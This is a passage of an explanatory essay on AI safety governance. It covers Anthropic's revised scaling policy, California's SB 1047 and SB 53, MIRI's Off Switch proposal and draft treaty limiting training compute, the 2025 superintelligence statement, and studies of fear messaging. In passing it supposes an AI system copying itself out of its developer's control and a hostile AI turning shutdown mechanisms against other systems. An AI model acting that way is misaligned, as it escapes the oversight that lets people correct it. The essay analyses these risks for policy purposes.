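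Anthropic also thought that no single company could implement some of the stricter safeguards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting weights against the most capable national intelligence services was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Meanwhile, American politicians had turned towards competition and economic growth. Anthropic could have made the higher levels easy to comply with by defining them loosely, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

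Karnofsky, who led the revision, added that the old policy gave the company a reason to deceive itself. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, perhaps for years, and he saw little public benefit in that. He didn't think its staff had made unreasonable judgements so far, but he had felt enormous pressure to find that a model was below the threshold. He also expected competitors to treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and thought that without convincing evidence of danger most people would see the pause as "crying wolf".

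Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports assess the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use. Karnofsky expected the company to find it easier to be honest in these reports, since it would no longer have to stop if it reported a high risk.

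In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explained that the old pledge was weaker than it looked. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent precautions. Karnofsky had recommended such escape clauses from the start, because without them careful companies might stop while careless ones went ahead.

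Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had described the pledge differently. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, one person said employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even when it was tempted to abandon it. Another argued that people had made career decisions because they trusted the pledge. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, but said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it has broken its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless.

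The most damaging criticism, that a company which can rewrite its promise whenever it likes has not promised anything, is slightly overstated, because breaking a public promise hurts a company's reputation, as it did Anthropic's. But the promise was weakest when it mattered most, because Anthropic would be most tempted to rewrite it when the precaution was most expensive. Anthropic also raised one of its thresholds considerably. The old policy set it at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the new policy set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic no longer promised to make a case, when a model reached the lower threshold, that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

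Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred honesty about this to a pledge the company would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, in which the company must explain why it decided to go ahead with a model, and which cover some unreleased models. But they warned that the company would largely be assessing itself, since outside review of a report is required only under narrow conditions. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments and not the reports. If one company cannot stop alone, they argued, Anthropic ought to campaign harder for laws that apply to everyone.

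The policy has kept changing, and METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions, up to 3.4.

Anthropic's retreat suggests that a company is unlikely to keep a promise to stop while its rivals continue, but it doesn't show that a halt is not a serious proposal. The 2023 pause letter had run into the same difficulty. Karnofsky agreed that the world can't leave the matter to the companies, although he thought there was little political support for strict regulation.

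### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had already tried to write such precautions into California law with SB 1047, which he introduced in February 2024. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The center's one-sentence statement from the year before had not assigned anyone a task.

The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as expensive modifications of such models. Before training one, a developer would have to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. After training, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on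 critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and, from 2026, have a yearly outside audit. The state's attorney general could sue developers who broke the law.

Andrew Ng complained that the bill created massive liabilities for science-fiction risks. He thought lawmakers should regulate harmful applications of AI rather than the underlying technology, because a developer cannot foresee everything others will do with a general-purpose model. Wiener replied that the bill only required the large laboratories to test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks, as they had already said they would. METR recorded that sixteen companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul that May to publish safety policies.

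Wiener's reply works well against a company such as OpenAI, which had made that promise in Seoul and opposed the bill. It would be odd for a company to test its models for dangers it considered fictional. The reply is weaker against Ng, who had promised nothing, because a company may take precautions to please its customers or the government even if the danger is remote. Even when a law and a voluntary policy require the same tests, a company cannot revise the law when it becomes inconvenient, which gave companies a reason to resist the bill and its supporters a reason to want it.

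Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, though he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, so it might make the public feel safe while missing smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

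A developer can easily measure the cost of a training run by counting the operations and adding up the bill, but cost is only a rough guide to danger. Capability is much closer to what lawmakers care about, but evaluators may disagree about it for a long time. Anthropic spent months trying to establish whether its models had crossed a biological threshold and still did not know. A law could use cost to decide which developers must run tests, and the test results to decide which precautions they must take. SB 1047 came close to this, because it used cost only to determine which models it covered, and its ban on release depended on the risk.

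Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the safety plan but left out the compulsory audit and the requirement to be able to shut a model down. Its main duty, as quoted by METR, is to write, publish and comply with a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. In it, a large developer must describe its capability thresholds, its precautions, its use of outside evaluators and how it reviews the results before it deploys a model or uses it extensively within the company. Anthropic noted that New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a framework. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

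A law like SB 53 legally requires a company to follow the plan it publishes, but the company writes the plan, so it can comply by promising little. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act is stricter on this point. Developers who sign it agree to continue developing or selling a model only if they determine its risks are acceptable, although they define the levels of risk themselves.

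### Six questions about a safety measure

These disputes suggest six questions to ask about any proposed safety measure. The list combines ideas from the sources, but none of them presents it in this form. The table applies the questions to Anthropic's policy before 2026 and to SB 1047.

| Question | Anthropic's policy before 2026 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | One company | Developers of very expensive models |
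| What do they do? | Strengthen safeguards, or pause if they cannot | Plan, test, hire auditors and withhold unreasonably risky models |
| What triggers it? | A model reaches a capability threshold | The cost and computing power of training, then the risk of critical harm |
| How is it checked? | Mostly by the company's own tests | By outside auditors and the attorney general |
| What does it cost? | A manageable amount at ASL-3, perhaps years of delay above it | Compliance, possible lawsuits and some delayed or cancelled releases |
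| What would end it? | Adequate safeguards, or a rival without them | For a withheld model, safeguards that make the risk reasonable; for the other duties, a change in the law |

A real safety measure assigns a task to someone who can carry it out. "Society should make AI safe" doesn't assign the task to anyone, and a pledge by one company may commit it to something it can't do alone.

If we know what the people responsible for a safety measure would do, we can compare the measure with what would happen anyway. This comparison helps identify safetywashing, since a developer that promises to improve its TruthfulQA score may be able to keep that promise just by building its next model. The measure's trigger should be observable before the harm occurs, and it should be clear who decides in doubtful cases. Anthropic handled doubt by applying its ASL-3 safeguards when it could no longer rule the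 danger out. It could afford to do this with software filters, but a pause under the same rule would have been much more expensive.

A safety check is worth little if the checker loses money by finding a problem. Karnofsky described this pressure inside a company he considered sincere about safety, so the need for outside auditors does not depend on developers being dishonest.

A proposal for a safety measure should count both the money it requires and the benefits people lose while they wait. Leaving out those lost benefits is one of the faults that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues found in alarmist rhetoric. But a measure isn't vague just because it is expensive or delays large benefits.

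The last question applies most obviously to a pause, but any burdensome precaution needs an end condition or a review date. People should be able to recognise when the condition has been met. Anthropic's old policy had such a condition for ASL-3, which it had described in detail, but not for the higher levels, where nobody had defined the safeguards that would allow training to resume.

A measure can have a clear answer to every question and still be a bad idea, as xAI's tolerance for dishonesty shows. The questions also don't measure the danger, so they can't show whether the warning behind a proposal is exaggerated. They apply equally to a halt and to a rule for developers, and in 2024 and 2025 advocates of a halt began to publish plans detailed enough to answer them.

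## 2024 to 2025: calls to halt written out as detailed proposals

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a cap on computing power and for international agreements to enforce it, but he did not say how high the cap should be or what the agreements should contain. That November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) noted that many people wanted international control of AI but few had tried to write a concrete proposal. It set out a treaty that borrowed principles from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons.

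Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), produced much more detailed plans. It had mostly done technical research, but in early 2024 it announced that it was turning to policy and public communication. In 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a research agenda and then a complete draft agreement.

### The Off Switch

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argued for a worldwide halt to frontier AI, perhaps for decades, until researchers have good reason to think they can continue without a catastrophe. They knew that governments did not want a halt, so they mainly asked humanity to "preserve the option to halt" by building an *Off Switch*, their name for the technical, legal and institutional means of shutting down dangerous AI projects everywhere.

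Barnett and Scher put the option first because a government could not improvise a halt. A president who decided tomorrow to stop AI development would need to know which laws allowed it, where the chips were, and whether laboratories abroad had stopped too. Building the switch commits nobody to using it, so people who disagree about the danger could agree to build it, much as they could agree on an if-then commitment. Barnett and Scher also expected it to help against terrorists. Even if the switch were never used, someone who thinks the risk negligible would have to accept worldwide monitoring, and might reasonably ask who would control the switch. Barnett and Scher asked this too, along with how to stop a hostile AI from using the switch against other AI systems.

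The monitoring would depend mainly on tracking specialised chips, as in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 plan. Barnett and Scher warned that this might not work for ever, because better algorithms need fewer chips and more countries may learn to make their own.

They expected a halt to develop in stages. In an emergency, such as an AI system copying itself out of its developer's control, governments would first deal with that system. A pause of months or years would follow. If American companies were far enough ahead, the United States could stop first and use its lead to negotiate; otherwise, China would have to stop at the same time. Only then would countries have the institutions for a moratorium lasting many years.

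Barnett and Scher compared this plan with three other futures and rated the danger in each.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government races to build superintelligence first | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, roughly as in 2025 | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Great powers threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

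The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they apply to a halt in which countries cooperate. A halt that left secret projects running in a few countries would probably deserve worse ratings for both war and loss of control.

The agenda lists about 400 research questions. Its authors considered one of the most important to be what an Off Switch would look like in detail, because plans for one "currently don't have a concrete goal". Critics who said in May 2025 that nobody had worked out how to halt AI could therefore have cited advocates of a halt in support.

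### A draft agreement

Six months later MIRI published a detailed answer, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues called their numbers best guesses and expected negotiators to change them.

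They would have preferred to limit AI systems by capability, but nobody can reliably predict capability before training, so they limited the number of arithmetic operations used in training instead.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers report the run beforehand and use only approved methods; American and Chinese inspectors must both consent |
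| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that already exists | Banned |

This draft bans all training above 10²⁴ operations, while California's SB 1047 would have applied only above 10²⁶, a level a hundred times higher. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the draft's limit. The draft would allow people to keep using these models but not to train them much further.

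The draft also limits unsupervised hardware. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Under optimistic assumptions, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 16 would take about a week to complete a run of 10²² operations and two years to complete one of 10²⁴. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the lower threshold but would struggle to reach the banned level.

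Countries would have 120 days to find their larger clusters, register them and move them into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues thought that intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 such chips and probably one with 10,000. They were unsure about 1,000, and expected clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips would be easier to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them.

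Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing AI services, so inspectors would have to distinguish this permitted use from forbidden training. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables, which would let them run a model but not train one, because training requires chips to exchange much more data. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. The researchers did not trust existing chips to report their own activity accurately, and thought secure technology for this might take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to work on site or keep the chips switched off.

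Limits on hardware would soon fail if algorithms kept improving. By one estimate, the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which 16 chips can perform in a week.

Scher and colleagues proposed restricting research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue. Scher and colleagues admitted that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". To enforce the restrictions, officials would interview AI researchers, keep track of where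 they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, so monitoring them may be practical. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that enforcement would be much less effective against a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. If a country suspected a secret project elsewhere, the council could order an inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China, the two countries the agreement most needs to check, could each block inspections at home. Their intelligence services would still watch each other, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

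Enforcement would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, a member could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. Yudkowsky had proposed airstrikes in 2023, and the draft sets conditions for them. The attacker must publish what it is targeting and what would end the attack, and may not annex territory. Other members agree not to retaliate.

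A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face attack afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. The researchers were thinking of North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions.

The agreement has no end date. The researchers suggested that governments might lift it once the field of *alignment*, which studies how to give AI systems the goals that people intend, had several years of success and experts agreed that its methods worked. They also wanted controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build the AI. These conditions are more specific than the pause letter's, although negotiators would still have to decide how many years of success were enough and which experts had to agree.

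Scher and colleagues sketched a gradual path, since they did not expect anyone to sign all this at once. It starts with joint declarations and shared information about data centres, and binding limits come only later.

### The wish not to sound alarmist

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction, and that the world should therefore stop developing it.

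The book's twelfth chapter is titled "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist". The online companion page of the same title lists among the chapter's subjects how scientists and engineers talk about the danger, and how policymakers talk about it or fail to. Yudkowsky and Soares thus treated the wish not to sound alarmist as part of the problem to be explained.

Critch and Krueger had already warned that experts can understate a risk for fear of seeming alarmist. But officials who see no danger also stay silent, so silence is weak evidence that an official is privately worried.

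Neil Chilson's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, called the book's remedy extreme and also rejected its diagnosis, so no ban could satisfy him, however well drafted.

A similar exchange took place in the magazine *Persuasion*, where Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. The reply, *The misguided panic about superintelligence*, associated his argument with "doomer circles" and compared it to films about robots running amok, while accepting that advanced AI needs appropriate regulation. Critics evidently apply the "doomer" label even to people who propose remedies, since Miotti had also co-written a plan for a multinational AI consortium in 2023. The comparison with films is irrelevant, because novelists wrote about atomic bombs before physicists built one.

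### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter text. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which was to stay in force until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. The institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, also praised AI tools that could help people flourish.

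Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. More than 50,000 people eventually signed, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. In a poll published with the statement, 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The second option was worded so unattractively that its low score is weak evidence about support for ordinary AI development.

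One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that the statement called for a ban, unlike the temporary pause requested in 2023. The ban might still have less effect at first than a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who also signed, pointed out in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* that the statement left ordinary AI alone. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off should expect a reasonable version of the ban to change almost nothing for years. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, did not expect even human-level AI soon but still called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

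Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected that the signatories had named no mechanism. He thought any version precise enough to enforce "would not feel nice to sign". He explained why that November in a debate with Max Tegmark, the institute's president, transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*.

Ball said that a law banning superintelligence would have to define it. He expected that by about 2030 an AI system might have solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and be better than anyone at programming and legal reasoning, without being able to overthrow a government. A definition broad enough to cover the dangerous systems would probably cover this one too. He thought that in practice officials would allow GPT-6 and decide that GPT-7 was too frightening. Somebody would then have to build large parts of the forbidden system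 to find out whether it was safe. Only an approved group could do so, which would give it a monopoly, perhaps run by a cartel of governments.

Ball's opponents replied that people may agree on an aim before they have a plan for achieving it. The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent because they let people learn how many others share their concern and then work out a plan. Tegmark noted that campaigners had demanded an end to child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, signed the statement because he thought it was common sense, and acknowledged that it was "not an actual detailed policy proposal".

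This is a good defence of publishing a short statement. MIRI's draft appeared the following month and cited the statement as the aim it was meant to put into practice. But people who share an aim may disagree once they see a detailed design, and some signatories may object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres or to a ban on publishing research.

In the debate Tegmark proposed a mechanism that needed no definition of superintelligence. Companies would have to satisfy independent experts that a powerful system was safe enough, as drug companies must for new drugs. He cited the sedative thalidomide, which he said had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without limbs. This was wrong, because American regulators refused to approve the drug and most of its victims were born elsewhere. The real history supports his proposal better than his version did, because it shows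 a safety review limiting the harm.

Ball answered that Tegmark was now describing licences, not a ban. He added that aviation regulators check whether a manufacturer's parts and procedures meet detailed standards, rather than asking it to prove that its aircraft will never crash. But nobody has such standards for a machine more intelligent than its inspectors. Until somebody writes them, Tegmark's experts would have to either refuse every application, which would amount to a halt, or approve systems on evidence they could not judge.

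Ball conceded that he would have stayed silent if the statement had called for a permanent ban. He was worried by the promise to lift the ban after a proof of safety, because someone would have to do the research needed for that proof. Kokotajlo had assumed that this condition was there to reassure people like Ball.

### The proposals side by side

These texts differ considerably on the six questions from the discussion of safety measures. For comparison, the last column describes OpenAI's if-then commitment about models with "Critical" capabilities.

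| Question | 2023 pause letter | 2025 statement | MIRI's draft agreement | OpenAI's promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | AI laboratories, or governments if they delay | Not stated | The United States and China, then other countries | One company |
| What do they do? | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Prohibit superintelligence | Cap training, track chips and restrict research | Halt development of the model |
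| What triggers it? | Nothing further; it starts at once | Nothing further; it starts at once | The agreement takes effect; limits then depend on operations and cluster size | A model reaches the "Critical" level |
| How is it checked? | The pause must be verifiable, by unstated means | Not stated | Inspectors, chip registers, intelligence services and whistleblowers | The company's own tests and leadership |
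| What does it cost? | At least six months without more powerful models | The benefits of superintelligence while the ban lasts | More capable general AI, perhaps for decades; some freedom of research; a risk of armed conflict | Delay while rivals continue |
| What would end it? | Shared safety protocols, after at least six months | Scientific consensus and public support | Success in alignment and other conditions still to be negotiated | Adequate safeguards, or a decision to accept the risk |

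Ball was right that the statement is not concrete. It says what should not exist but leaves open who would prevent it. That complaint does not apply to MIRI's draft, which is more specific than OpenAI's promise on almost every point. It is concrete enough for critics to argue that 16 chips is the wrong limit or that China would never admit the inspectors, and several such objections are serious.

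### Would it work?

Scher and colleagues conceded that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign an agreement. They believed leaders would act if they understood the danger, but leaders may understand the argument and still reject it. According to the Washington state broadcaster TVW, President Trump has emphasised winning the race with China and prefers voluntary testing.

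The plan is detailed even though it lacks political support, and that support could change. A more lasting problem is that the plan depends on the state of the technology. The researchers designed it for AI systems that could not yet do much to advance AI research. Once AI systems can do so, governments would have to supervise how people use them as well as which systems people train, and the researchers warned that this might become impossible. Supporters can treat that as a reason to hurry, but a plan that works only if governments adopt it early is unlikely to succeed when they show no sign of doing so. This is perhaps the best argument for building the Off Switch first.

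### Who would hold the power?

The draft would give two governments a veto over large parts of computer science. Ball feared a cartel, and Yann LeCun told TVW's viewers that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger".

Scher and colleagues acknowledged that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argued that the existing course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". They reasoned that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but a weak one for LeCun, who doesn't expect current methods to produce it. He would see the proposal as giving governments more power to prevent a threat that is only speculative.

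MIRI's own earlier ratings were also less favourable to a halt. In May, Barnett and Scher had rated the danger of lasting bad government as medium under either a halt or light regulation. Both also worked on the later draft, which calls the danger far greater under light regulation without explaining the change.

### What about countries that refuse?

Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but other countries continued, one of them might catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues hoped to attract those countries by letting only members buy chips. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips but has an awkward diplomatic position, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

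The nuclear precedent offers limited reassurance. The non-proliferation treaty has 191 parties, and its supporters credit it with limiting the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it, and North Korea built them after leaving. That is a respectable record for nuclear weapons, but it would fall short for superintelligence, which the researchers insisted nobody could be allowed to build even once.

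This is why the draft relies on force. Members would promise not to retaliate against an attack on a data centre, but a country outside the agreement would have made no such promise and might have nuclear weapons. Requiring the attacker to explain itself publicly could reduce the chance of misunderstanding, but it would not persuade a government that considered its data centre essential to its defence.

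### What would people lose?

Under the draft, people could keep using existing AI, and regulators could exempt work such as self-driving cars and medical technology from the training limits. People would lose the benefits of general systems more capable than those of 2025, including the AI mathematician and scientist that Ball described. Scher and colleagues listed this loss among the draft's drawbacks, along with losses to industry and financial markets, but did not estimate the size of these losses.

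A rough calculation shows why the two sides weigh them so differently. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that more advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, and that a halt delays this but removes all risk of extinction for the 8 billion people now alive. Each year of delay then means 6 million more deaths. With a 10% risk of extinction, the figure Scher and colleagues used, the halt saves 800 million lives on average, as many as would be lost in about 133 years of delay. In the debate, Ball put the risk at 0.01%, though he later said he had made the number up on the spot. At that risk, the halt saves 800,000 lives on average, as many as would be lost in about seven weeks of delay.

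The result depends on the assumptions. Counting people not yet born would favour the halt, while allowing for the chance that the halt fails or that enforcing it starts a war would count against it.

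## What studies found about distraction, fatalism and false alarms

People who call warnings about AI alarmist often argue that talk of extinction does harm because it distracts the public from what AI is already doing, makes people fatalistic, and leaves them less likely to trust a better-founded warning later. Nobody can yet check whether AI will destroy humanity, but researchers can test how people respond to such messages, and they have tested several of these claims.

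### Distraction from present harms

In June 2023, shortly after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Bender, Gebru and their co-authors had made much the same complaint about the pause letter.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading such warnings makes people care less about present harms. They recorded their hypotheses and methods in advance (preregistration), then ran three online experiments with 10,800 British and American participants. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate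 harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows those ratings.

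| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

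A p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they were testing 69 hypotheses, some of which would have looked significant by chance. Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that is clearly more than chance. The p-value for the fall of 0.42 is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the fall disappeared when the researchers repeated the question with a larger sample.

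This is good evidence against a strong form of the distraction claim, but the results are mixed, so "do not distract" in the title is slightly too strong. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich news release, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, arguing that one worry about AI tends to strengthen another. The increase in the first experiment fits that idea, but the third experiment did not clearly confirm it.

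Participants read five headlines once, and months of news coverage might affect them differently. They could also rate every risk as worrying, whereas ministers have limited budgets and newspapers have limited space on the front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human-like, notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction of individuals but don't establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can cause documented harms to be overlooked.

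Events after the spring of 2023 suggest that institutions differed in how much they focused on existential risk. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $0.57 million over five years in 2021. President Biden's executive order on AI in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers thought existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

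One analysis of Google searches from January 2022 onwards estimated how interest in other subjects changed when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by the same amount, and most of the other estimates were too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. The analysis accounted for general interest in AI but assumed that nothing else affected interest in two subjects at once, although a lawsuit or a new product could easily have done so.

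None of the evidence about institutions shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction. ChatGPT made people much more interested in every aspect of AI, so money and attention for present harms could have grown even if that talk held them back. ChatGPT also complicates the case for distraction. Some critics argue that warnings of extinction distract people by increasing hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment then caused the worry. Even if the warnings did bring in money, critics would still have to show that the money drew attention away from present harms. They would make a stronger case by showing which problem lost time or funding because of a particular decision, such as the summit's agenda.

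### Fear and what people can do about it

Much of the evidence on whether frightening messages make people give up comes from medicine, where researchers have studied fear appeals for more than fifty years. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, researchers compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of a group shown a frightening message with those of a group shown a less frightening one or none.

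The frightening messages had a modest average effect in the intended direction, with *d* = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). Here *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message ended up closer to its recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages worked less well without efficacy information but did not backfire on average. Several theories predict that fear works only when the message includes this information, and some people expect a frightening message without it to backfire. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. The study also found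 that more frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones.

Results varied widely between experiments. In Wong and Cappella's experiment, with about 550 people, a frightening message had no effect without efficacy information (*d* = −0.01) and a large effect with it (0.81). But when Wurtele and Maddux tested four versions of a message about exercise, the version without any efficacy information had the largest effect (1.42), though each comparison involved only 40 women.

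Some health researchers oppose fear appeals, arguing that frightening messages provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. The University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts the 2015 results with a 2013 meta-analysis of six studies, which found that fear had a limited effect when people felt able to act. The two sides disagree about how much fear adds, but both consider efficacy information important.

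The results from Tannenbaum and colleagues don't apply directly to Geoffrey Hinton, who warned about AI and said that he had no solution, because efficacy information is different from a recommendation. A poster that tells people to get a syphilis test makes a recommendation, and it adds efficacy information if it says that the test is easy and that treatment works. Tannenbaum and colleagues define a fear appeal as a message that recommends something, so even their messages without efficacy information told people what to do. Their results count against the general claim that fear backfires, but they don't show what happens when a warning recommends nothing.

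Health messages also concern things that individuals can do for themselves, such as stopping smoking, whereas a frightened newspaper reader cannot make a data centre safe. A campaigner could ask the reader to write to a politician. The meta-analysis offers mild support for this approach, because fear appeals worked better when they recommended a single act than when they recommended a lasting habit. The campaigner would still have to describe the likely effect honestly, since telling people that one letter will prevent extinction would also be an exaggeration.

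In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI itself on 1,063 respondents. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and do not see how the danger affects them. They report that concern rises when messages deal with nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The researchers work for organisations involved in campaigning and advocacy, so they have a practical reason to find out which messages work, but also a stake in the findings.

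Their point about personal relevance agrees with the health research, in which messages worked better when they stressed the reader's own risk. Their point about death has less support. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions about messages that mention death and confirmed none, although 89 of their 248 samples involved such messages. Switching to nearer harms may also fail to help someone who wants to prevent extinction. A message about jobs may make people worry about jobs, which helps that person only if the same policy deals with both.

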